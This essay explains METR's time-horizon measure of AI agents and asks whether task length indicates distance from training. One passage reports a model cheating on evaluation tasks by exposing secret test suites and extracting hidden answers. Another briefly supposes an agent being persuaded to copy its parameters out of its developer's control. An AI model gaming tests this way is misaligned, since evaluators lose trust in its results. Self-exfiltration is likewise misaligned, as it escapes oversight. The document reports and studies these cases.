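# Task length as a measure of how far an AI agent must generalise

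## How time horizons are measured and how agents are trained

A time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent is a language model joined to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools such as a command line and feeds the result of each action back to it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has kept a running chart of it since.

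A task's length may indicate how far the task is from anything in the agent's training, but this depends on how METR measures time horizons and how developers train the agents.

### Timing the humans

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks. Of these, 97 are software tasks from HCAST that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are problems in machine-learning research engineering from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. The other 66 are from a new set, Software Atomic Actions, and are single steps of a programmer's work that take one to 30 seconds.

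One of the shortest tasks is a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes people about three seconds. In a 56-minute task, the agent gets example files in two formats and has to infer the conversion rules and write a Python script that converts one format into the other. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent has to write custom code for a graphics processor, aim for a thirtyfold speedup and keep all of the tool's functions intact.

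METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them as they attempted the tasks. Task length, written t, is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For n successes, this is the nth root of the product of their times. Two successes of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, while their ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which ratios matter, and it keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure.

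The task length t excludes failed human attempts. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, so the lengths of these longer tasks are based on about half of the attempts. Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so they used their own estimates.

The people also started each task without knowing the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current chart, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who would take longer than someone already familiar with the work. The same page does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. The parts of a long task, in METR's sense, depend on each other, as when an engineer debugs a complex system and each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone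 who remembers the earlier ones.

### From results to a horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times (about eight in the 2025 study, six in later evaluations), and every attempt has to count as a success or a failure. Many tasks are pass-or-fail to begin with. Where the score is continuous, METR sets a threshold at human level. For HCAST this is the target score that the human was trying to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of human attempts lasting seven to nine hours. METR then fits a curve to the results:

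p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here p is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task, t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers come close to 100%, and large negative numbers come close to 0%. When a task is as long as the agent's horizon, log h − log t is zero, so p is 50% whatever the value of β. Given the human times, the fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures.

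Kwa and colleagues at METR adapted their approach from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing. They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, whereas item response theory estimates difficulty from the test-takers' results.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, can serve as the worked case. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays METR's original figures for it: a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. So h is 137 minutes. The 80% figure then fixes β. The logistic function reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.386, and with natural logarithms log 137 − log 25 is about 1.701, so β is 1.386 divided by 1.701, or roughly 0.81. Other lengths put into the formula give these predictions:

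| Task length | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 16 hours | 17% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.57, so GPT-5 has a 25% chance of completing a task that takes a full workday but still fails about 10% of ten-minute tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a similar spread in other models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

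When an agent has a predicted success rate of 50% at a given task length, its chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of that length. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length therefore often differ consistently in how hard they are for the agent, so something besides length also affects whether it succeeds.

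The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. In the new fit, difficulty for the AI systems barely increased with task length between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and stayed close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

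### The latest values and their ceiling

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The GPT-5 figure is higher than in the worked case because METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new set, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error.

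In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder, puts the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.5 hours up to 55. METR also added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

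The trouble arises because the curve locates h where success crosses 50%, which requires tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Only five of the 228 tasks reach 16 hours, so estimates at the top of the scale depend on a handful of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to limit its estimate from above, and its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured, so the lengths of some of these tasks are uncertain too. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that agents had nearly exhausted the new set and that it would need longer tasks.

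Cheating widened the uncertainty further. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same basic scaffold. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a task's secret test suite. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

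All three calculations used the same model and the same recorded behaviour, yet the highest result is more than twenty times the lowest. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In the full title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America describes the human times for these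 tasks as estimates. The longer tasks ease the shortage at the top of the scale, but it is still uncertain how long a person would need to complete them.

### What training consists of

Developers build the models behind these agents in stages. In pretraining, a neural network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text that includes books, web pages and computer code. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Over many adjustments, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much about how people reason in writing, but it isn't rewarded at this stage for completing tasks.

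In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward reflects how well the attempt went, and an algorithm makes the kinds of action that led to high rewards more likely in future. One complete attempt, from the first instruction to the final result, is called an episode. The method is easiest to run at scale when a program can mark the attempts. For a programming task, the check may be a set of tests that the code must pass, and for a maths problem, a comparison with a known answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article on the first update to their 2025 International AI Safety Report, note that all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the striking gains have come where answers are easy to verify. Success in choosing a new research direction is harder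 to check because it is ill-defined and may take years to show.

An agent's training distribution is the range of tasks, situations and feedback it meets across these stages, together with how often it meets each. Suppose a developer trains an agent on programming exercises, nearly all in Python and all with automatic tests, and nine in ten would take a person less than an hour. A new half-hour Python exercise comes from the same distribution. But the agent has seldom or never met a task like moving a company's payment records to a new system over three weeks, with colleagues to consult and no tests to run. A distribution shift occurs when the cases an agent faces in use differ from those in training, in kind or in frequency.

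A model generalises when it applies what it learned to cases it did not train on. A model that does well on the fresh Python exercise has generalised within its training distribution, as trained models ordinarily do. Doing well on the payment records would require generalising under a distribution shift, and training results offer much less assurance that a model can do that. Training shapes behaviour only through the cases it includes, and different habits can fit those cases equally well. An agent rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to write correct code or to do whatever makes tests pass, and nobody could tell these habits apart on simple exercises. Generalisation therefore concerns how an agent behaves as well as what it is able to do. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by accessing hidden tests, it behaved as an agent with the second habit would, though METR thinks that the wording of prompts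 and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

METR's tasks closely resemble those on which reinforcement learning works best, because they are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. An eight-hour task from the set may be longer than most of an agent's training episodes but resemble them in almost every other way. Some of the new tasks in the November update differ. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America gives no human times for either task, so these results cannot show whether length played a part, but they make it plausible that the kind of task matters a great deal.

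### Capability and distance

Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon to express what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. The task lengths in the formula come from human professionals, and the horizon and slope come from the agent's own results. None of these describes the agent's training. A task therefore has the same t for two agents with entirely different training, although its distance from their training would differ.

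A task's measured length also depends partly on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues timed two groups on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore prefers to use times from people with little prior context. But the choice of group doesn't change the agent's training or how far the task is from that training.

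An agent might also fail at a long task that is close to its training because each step is a chance to make a mistake, and a job of four hundred familiar steps has four hundred such chances. Conversely, a two-minute puzzle in an invented notation could be unlike anything the agent has encountered. Task length can stand in for distance from training only if longer tasks are systematically less like the training distribution, and if that difference explains failures that the number of steps alone does not. METR built the time horizon to measure capability, and its success at that would not show that either condition holds.

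## What it means for a task to be far from training

A task can be far from an agent's training in several ways, and its length matters more for some of them than for others.

### Four kinds of distance

In the simplest case, a task is far from training because it involves unfamiliar content or skills. For example, a bank might want an agent to repair a program in a language that the bank invented in the 1980s and never described publicly. The agent has seen no examples of the language, so even a ten-minute repair is far from its training.

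A task can also combine familiar skills in a longer sequence than any the agent trained on. An agent may have practised upgrading a website's software from one version to the next. If a customer needs nine upgrades in a row, each one resembles the training tasks, but the agent has never had to keep nine of them consistent with one another.

An agent's own earlier actions can produce situations that its training did not include. For example, it might misread a date field in the first hour of a project. By the fifth hour, it is working on a program that repeats the mistake in thirty places, and its training data contains no such program. The agent would not encounter that program in a second attempt without the mistake, so this kind of distance depends on the attempt as well as the task. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors once its earlier ones are in its context, may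 then add further mistakes.

Finally, an agent can face conditions under which it never received feedback. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former researcher on neural-network models of the brain, describes a user who argues persuasively that an agent must help to copy its own parameters out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. The agent may know the subject from many stories it read during pretraining, but if no episode ever rewarded or penalised a choice like this, its behaviour depends on habits it formed on other tasks. Such gaps are probably more common where developers don't know in advance what would count as a solution. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, points out that developers can often train a model on a problem when they do know this, but many important problems have no such criteria.

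Of these differences from training, only the longer sequence depends on length by definition. The bank's repair takes ten minutes, and the request to copy the parameters could come in the first minute of a conversation. Long tasks give an agent more chances to create strange situations for itself, though a careful agent might finish a long task without creating any.

In practice these distances are easy to confuse. A long sequence of familiar steps usually also contains combinations that are new to the agent, and a model can fail on a new combination even at a familiar length. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves every letter one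 place to the left and puts the first letter at the end, which gives PPLEA. They trained the models on three of the four ways of applying two operations in a row, then tested them on the fourth, two moves to the left.

When a test used only combinations from training, the models got the whole worked solution right every time. On the combination missing from training, they got it right in 0.01% of cases, although both steps were familiar and the sequence was no longer than before. These models were trained only on letter strings, so we can infer little about a leading model from the size of the drop. But failure on a longer sequence isn't by itself evidence that length caused the failure.

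### Close in most respects and far in one

*Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the training data to an island. For a network that learns to recognise forks in pictures, a new fork of a familiar design is near the shore, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is far out to sea.

Other cases are harder to place. If the network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is like a lake on the island, with training data nearly all around it. If the training forks had three to five tines, a six-tined fork is in a bay, because its material, shape, lighting and viewing angle are all within the range of the training pictures and only its number of tines is outside. The essay predicts that networks will get such forks wrong quite often. It argues that labelling cases as either inside or outside the training distribution is too crude,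 because generalisation depends on how far out a case is and in what respects.

A task can resemble an agent's training in most respects and still differ in one that matters. Suppose an agent practised thousands of database jobs on disposable copies, where a mistake led only to a failed episode, and a company then gives it access to the live database. The programming language, tools, instructions and job length may all be typical of its training, and the only difference is that a deletion is now permanent. Averaging similarity over all these features would place the job very close to training and hide that difference. Length is only one such feature, so a job can be well within the trained range on length and far outside it on another.

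### What a usable distance must do

A useful measure of a task's distance from training has to depend on the training data, since otherwise it would describe only the task. It also has to increase with how likely the agent is to fail, because any two tasks differ in many ways, most of which don't affect the agent, such as the variable names in a program. When the concern is the agent's conduct rather than its competence, failure means departing from the conduct its developer trained for.

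A measure that rises with failure may not measure distance from training, because agents also fail at familiar tasks that are hard. For example, an agent trained on thousands of codebreaking exercises may still fail at the next one because the search is enormous. That failure is not evidence about how the agent generalises. A usable measure of distance must therefore distinguish unfamiliar tasks from familiar but hard ones.

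The theory of domain adaptation, which studies models that train on one distribution and work on another, keeps these apart. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), guarantees about a model's error on the new distribution contain three main terms:

- the model's error on the distribution it trained on, which is high for tasks that are familiar but hard
- the divergence between the two distributions, which is high when the new cases look different
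- the combined error of the single rule that would do best on both distributions

The last term covers a case that the divergence misses. In an American office, 04/05 means the fifth of April, while in a British office it means the fourth of May. No single reading is right in both places, so an agent that learned the American one will misread the date in Britain even if the documents look identical.

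A small amount of extra training can show whether a model fails at a task because it is unfamiliar or because it is hard. Zhao and colleagues trained their failing models further on data in which about 15 in every 100,000 examples came from the unseen kind of problem. The models quickly learned to solve it, so their failure was due to unfamiliarity. If a model still failed after plenty of similar examples, that would suggest the task was hard.

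### Distances computed from training data

One general way to compare training with testing is the total variation distance, which Zhao and colleagues use in their theory. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases, and it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose nine in ten training tasks are in Python and the rest in JavaScript, while the test tasks are half and half. If the tasks within each language are otherwise alike, the distance is 0.4. The theory limits how much worse a model can do on the test tasks:

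test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling term

Here Δ is the distance, B is the largest possible error on a single case, and the sampling term shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error. If every test task were in JavaScript, Δ would rise to 0.9, yet an agent with enough JavaScript practice might pass them all. Total variation distance depends on the training data, but a larger distance doesn't reliably mean more failures.

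Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived a measure that does much better, in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. In this setting the pattern is a linear rule. The model sees a series of inputs x, each a list of d numbers, and an output y for each:

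y = ⟨x, w⟩ + noise

The expression ⟨x, w⟩ is the sum of each number in x times the matching number in w. The list w holds the weights of the hidden rule, and every new w is a new task. The model has to infer the rule from the examples well enough to predict y for a new x.

A table of numbers called a covariance matrix records how much the weights vary from task to task, and in which directions. C_train is the matrix for the training tasks and C_test the matrix for the test tasks. Letey and colleagues show that the test error splits into two parts. One part does not depend on whether the two sets of tasks vary in the same directions. The other is the misalignment error:

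misalignment error = tr(C_test K) / d

The symbol tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix K depends on the noise, the number of distinct training tasks, the number of examples per task, and C_train. It is larger in directions where the training tasks varied less. A test task therefore has a high expected error if its answer depends on weights that were nearly always close to zero in training.

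A simpler relative of this measure, which Letey and colleagues use to build intuition, replaces K with the inverse of C_train. With two independent weights, it is the average of each weight's variance in testing divided by its variance in training. Suppose the variances in training were 1.8 for the first weight and 0.2 for the second:

| Test tasks | Variances in testing | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
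| Same distribution as training | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1 |
| Only the first weight varies | 2 and 0 | 0.56 |
| Only the second weight varies | 0 and 2 | 5 |

The total variance is 2 in every row, so the scores differ only because the tasks depend on different weights. Tests that depend only on the first weight get a lower score than tests from the training distribution. Letey and colleagues prove a similar result for their full measure when there is enough training data. For a given total variance, the model's error is lowest when the test tasks vary only in the direction that varied most in training. Test tasks can therefore be easier because they differ from the training distribution.

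They derived the measure for a simplified linear model, then checked it on a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Across many sets of test tasks, the rank correlation between the misalignment scores and the model's errors was 0.99, where 1 would mean that both put the sets in the same order. The correlations for three other measures were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.39.

Nobody can yet measure how far a task is from a leading AI agent's training, because developers don't disclose what their models trained on. Zhao and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to applying their approach to such models. They got around it by inventing problems that two existing models answered at random, then training those models further on data they controlled. This shows how a model responds to a known addition to its training, but not how far an ordinary software project is from everything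 the model learned before.

Disclosure wouldn't solve the whole problem either. In linear regression, a task is a list of weights, so two tasks can clearly vary in the same direction, but there is no agreed list of numbers that describes moving a payment system or debugging a compiler. Zhao and colleagues divide distance into differences of task, length and format, and assume that the total rises with each. They don't specify how much each one counts, and this could vary from model to model.

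### Human time in three cases

Human time is much easier to obtain, but it fares badly as a distance when the training data and the task length come apart.

Copying a thousand invoices into a spreadsheet at three minutes each takes a clerk 50 hours, 600 times as long as a five-minute puzzle of a kind that no one has published before. But an agent may have seen the invoice job many times in training and never seen the puzzle. METR would count the invoices as a three-minute task done a thousand times, as with its thousand maths problems. If the clerk has to keep a running balance and check each invoice against all the earlier ones, however, the work is a single long task, because one person must do it in order. Its steps are still familiar. METR's definition also doesn't address the puzzle, which is short but unfamiliar.

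Suppose one agent trained on tasks of up to two hours and another regularly trained on tasks that take people a week. A task that takes a person 40 hours is much closer to the second agent's training. Zhao and colleagues produced a small-scale version of this difference by changing the mix of one-step and multi-step problems in training while keeping the total amount of data the same. A larger share of one-step problems made the models better at those and worse at two-step problems. Models trained only on problems with the same number of steps failed on problems with a different number.

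In the last case, the agent's training changes. A task takes people ten hours and has no public solution. Then someone posts a full solution online, and a developer trains its next model on it. The measured length stays the same, because people without prior context would still take ten hours, but the task is no longer new to the agent. Training on similar tasks can have the same effect without a leaked solution. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors accepts that anything a program can grade can become a training environment.

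An agent's time horizon could rise from two hours to eight because the agent generalises further from its training, or because its developer has added eight-hour tasks to the training. The tasks take humans equally long in either case, so human time can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

Raw human time doesn't depend on the training data, so it can at most be a proxy for distance from training. In March, METR (2026) listed refinements that it had not yet explored thoroughly, including a model in which a task's difficulty for AI systems can differ from its human time. It thought such refinements relatively unlikely to move the horizons outside their current margins of error. That may well be right, because a horizon pools results from many tasks. Errors about single tasks can cancel out in a horizon, but a measure of distance from training has to be accurate for each task.

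### The length ratio

The most charitable repair is to measure a task's length against the lengths in the agent's training. Call this the length ratio, r. It is a construction for the present discussion and not an established measure:

r = t / L

As before, t is the task's length. L is the length of the longest tasks the agent regularly trained on. For an agent that regularly trained on tasks of up to two hours, a 16-hour task has a ratio t/L of 8, which is three doublings beyond its training.

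The ratio resolves the case of the two agents. The 40-hour task has a ratio of 20, or a little over four doublings, for the agent that trained on two-hour tasks, and a ratio of 1 for the agent that trained on week-long tasks. The other two cases remain unresolved. For the first agent, the clerk's 50-hour ledger has a ratio of 25 and the five-minute puzzle has a ratio of about 0.04, so the puzzle still appears much closer to training. Posting one solution online also leaves the ratio unchanged, because one extra task doesn't change the lengths that an agent regularly trains on.

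Putting the ratio into METR's formula reveals a further limit. Since t equals r times L, the predicted chance of success becomes:

p = σ((log(h/L) − log r) × β)

For any one agent, the horizon h and the training length L are fixed, so the formula makes the same predictions as before. Results from a single agent therefore can't show whether it fails because a task is long or because the task is longer than those in its training. Only comparing agents with different training lengths could show that. If success depended only on the ratio of task length to training length, h/L would be the same for every agent, and an agent trained on tasks twice as long would have twice the horizon.

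That prediction is clear, but testing it on commercial models would require values of L that their developers don't publish. "Regularly" is also ambiguous. If 95% of an agent's training tasks took up to two hours and a few took ten, a 16-hour task could have a ratio of 8 or of 1.6. Counting in doublings also assumes that going from two hours to four is as large a step as going from eight to sixteen. Fithian's refit of METR's data, in which difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, is a reason to doubt that doublings are equal steps.

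### Whether hours are a common unit

Both raw human time and the length ratio assume that an hour of one task is comparable to an hour of another. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* disputes this, doubting that different kinds of difficulty all convert into "common, commensurate units of time cost". Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's task was three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand is hard because it takes so much physical energy, and factoring the first trillion digits of π is hard because it takes so much computation. Persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine is hard for reasons that have little to do with energy or computation.

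In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), an interview with a METR researcher who helped write the time-horizon paper, the interviewer compares multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Each takes a couple of minutes for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation, and most would call it the harder problem.

Rein's answer is the best defence of measuring tasks by human time. He says METR wants to leave expertise out because other benchmarks already test models on questions that few people can answer. Models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems while still struggling with everyday jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight. Timing people who already have the relevant expertise may come closer to measuring how many actions a task requires, and so to measuring what Rein calls agency, though he describes this as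 an open area.

METR also makes a narrower claim than the one the essay attacks. Its January note presents the growth trend on software and research tasks as the main result, and that trend only requires hours to rank broadly similar tasks sensibly. The Shannon and Amundsen examples do not contradict it, and METR itself reports that horizons can differ by orders of magnitude between domains. The essay accepts that a measure can be useful for prediction without reflecting anything fundamental, as long as it correlates well enough with what people want to predict.

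The defence works for the trend but makes human time a weaker measure of distance from training. METR times only people with the right expertise, which removes much of the effect of unfamiliar content on a task's measured length. A specialist may have taken years to learn a rare technique, but it adds only the minutes needed to apply it. An agent that never encountered the technique in training faces a much larger gap than those minutes indicate. Human time can still reflect the length of the sequence of steps and, less directly, the opportunities for an agent to go wrong.

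Even within software, a task's length isn't always a reliable guide to whether a model will succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. METR's note says that its author would expect pay to be a decent stand-in for hours of work and doesn't know why the correlation is missing. Pay also reflects other things, such as urgency and scarce skills, so the result doesn't refute a link between length and failure. Rein, in the interview with Filan, estimates only that length explains "a decent amount" of the variation in models' results, and says METR is looking for other properties of tasks that would explain more.

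## The argument that longer tasks lie further from training

The time a task takes humans could still track its distance from training if agents rarely practise long tasks. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, wrote in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) that language models struggle to stay coherent over time because "the longer the episode, the further off the training distribution they go".

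The remark belongs to a framework that Ngo calls t-AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, and Ngo wanted a scale rather than a single threshold. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short passage, a one-hour AGI at problem sets and most office tasks, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a new operating system. The time limit applies only to the humans. In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. His scale is more demanding than METR's, which measures only the length of the software tasks that an agent completes half the time.

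Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Developers train agents mostly on short tasks.
2. Long episodes are therefore rare in the training distribution.
3. Agents handle rare kinds of episode worse than common ones.
4. So the longer a task is, the further it lies from training.

The argument also depends on a link between task length and episode length, because task length is the time a person takes, while Ngo's sentence is about what the agent goes through. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Rein estimated in his AXRP podcast interview with Filan that agents took 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each one. A task that takes a person eight hours can therefore produce an episode of a few dozen actions. In *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long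 tasks*, a co-author of METR's time-horizon paper warns against treating human time as proportional to an agent's steps. Longer tasks probably produce longer episodes in general, but a task that takes people ten times as long need not produce an episode ten times as long.

### Why developers favour short tasks

The METR researcher gives two reasons to think models train mostly on short tasks: short tasks are easier to make, and a fixed budget of computing power covers more of them.

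Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, has estimated the computing cost. In Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, a model makes 64 attempts at each task, every attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $15. One task then costs this much per training run:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this result, which makes expensive tasks look cheap next to the computation. But at any token price, an attempt with ten times as many tokens costs about ten times as much, so each long task takes the place of about ten shorter ones.

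Someone also has to build the task and a reliable way to grade it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, found that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. In rare cases, an especially complex software task can cost $20,000.

Ngo adds that long episodes take more calendar time, which limits how much data a developer can collect. A developer that updates a model only after each batch of episodes finishes could fit about 52,000 rounds of updates into a year with ten-minute episodes, but only 52 with week-long ones. Running more copies of the model at once only adds episodes to each round. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would ease the limit for programming, but not for a job that involves waiting a week for a laboratory result.

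Difficulty is a fairly loose limit on the length of training tasks. Common training algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and favour what the better ones did, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. METR's formula predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 9% of 40-hour tasks, well above those minimums. The agent would never succeed at some of those tasks, but a developer could in principle train on many tasks far longer than its model's horizon. Cost and calendar time are stronger reasons to expect that most training tasks will be short.

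### Cotra's horizon length

Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, written years before METR's measurements, accounted for the computation that long training episodes require. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its inputs was horizon length, which is different from METR's time horizon. Horizon length is how much experience a model goes through, while learning a task, for each useful piece of information about how well it is doing.

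*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole on one hand, which gives feedback in under a second, with running a company, where feedback may take months or years. These delays, or horizon lengths, could differ by a factor of up to 100 million. Under the hypothesis, the computation needed to train a model of a given size rises in proportion to the horizon length, so learning to run a company would take up to 100 million times as much computation as learning to balance the pole.

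A commenter on the review breaks down Cotra's median estimate, as he or she remembers it, into three factors:

10¹⁶ × 10⁵ × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁵

The first factor is the number of calculations per second of the model's experience. The second is the horizon length, here about 100,000 seconds (28 hours). The third is the number of feedback loops the model must go through. With one-second loops and everything else unchanged, the total would fall from 10³⁵ calculations to 10³⁰. If estimates like this are even roughly right, no developer could afford to train a model mainly on long loops.

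Epoch's researcher tentatively concluded that nobody can use the hypothesis in practice to estimate training costs, partly because horizon length is hard to measure. Measuring it by experiment takes many careful training runs, and even world-class teams have probably got the related quantities wrong. Estimates based on thinking about the task tend to be too high, because much of the relevant feedback can arrive early. Someone learning to run a company, for example, gets much of it long before the annual results, and may discover a hiring mistake within a fortnight.

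The other difficulty is that developers can avoid much of the cost of training on long tasks. They can train a model on a series of progressively harder tasks, called a curriculum, or train it on one task and transfer what it learned to another. Both methods allow most of the training to use short feedback loops, with only a small amount on the long task itself. Language models are already trained this way to some extent. Pretraining gives feedback after every token, and reinforcement learning, which has longer loops, comes later.

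This finding supports the first half of the length argument, because it is a further reason to expect long episodes to be rare in training. But it weakens the second half, because a curriculum is only worth using if a model trained mostly on short tasks can go on to do long ones.

### How long training episodes are

The evidence on the length of training tasks is indirect. Barber and Denain's examples include fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes, finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of Airbnb, and making a pivot table in a copy of Excel. Most of these would take a person minutes, though a difficult bug might take hours. But their interviewees reported growing interest in longer tasks, and Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts that laboratories will turn to tasks whose feedback takes hours or days as training on existing tasks saturates.

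Mechanize measures length in tokens. It cites Epoch AI's finding that transcripts, the records of what models write during a task, appear to be growing fivefold each year, and it projects that a transcript for one training task will soon reach about half a million tokens. According to Rein, METR's agents had a budget of about 8 million tokens per attempt in 2025. An attempt that used all of it would be about 16 times as long as the projected training transcript. The METR researcher also guesses that models probably trained on tasks far shorter than the ones people might now give them, which take 16 hours and tens of millions of tokens.

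The highest figure comes from Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he said that, in his own view, developers won't run reinforcement learning over year-long episodes, but may run it over "a week or a month at most". He was guessing at an upper limit, as part of an argument about which goals such training would teach, and he didn't specify whether he meant a person's working week or a week of an agent running continuously. A person's working week is about 40 hours. An agent that ran continuously for a week at five times a person's speed would complete a task that takes a person 840 hours, or 21 working weeks.

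Whatever the current figure is, it won't stay fixed, and as it rises the same task gets closer to training. The length ratio of a 40-hour task changes as follows:

| Longest tasks regularly in training | Length ratio | Doublings beyond training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 5.3 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 3.3 |
| 16 hours | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 40 hours | 1 | 0 |

The task takes a person 40 hours in every row. A talk on training long-running agents, written up by AI Engineer (2026), describes "long horizon" as a relative measure, because a task that looked long a year ago may no longer be hard for a leading model.

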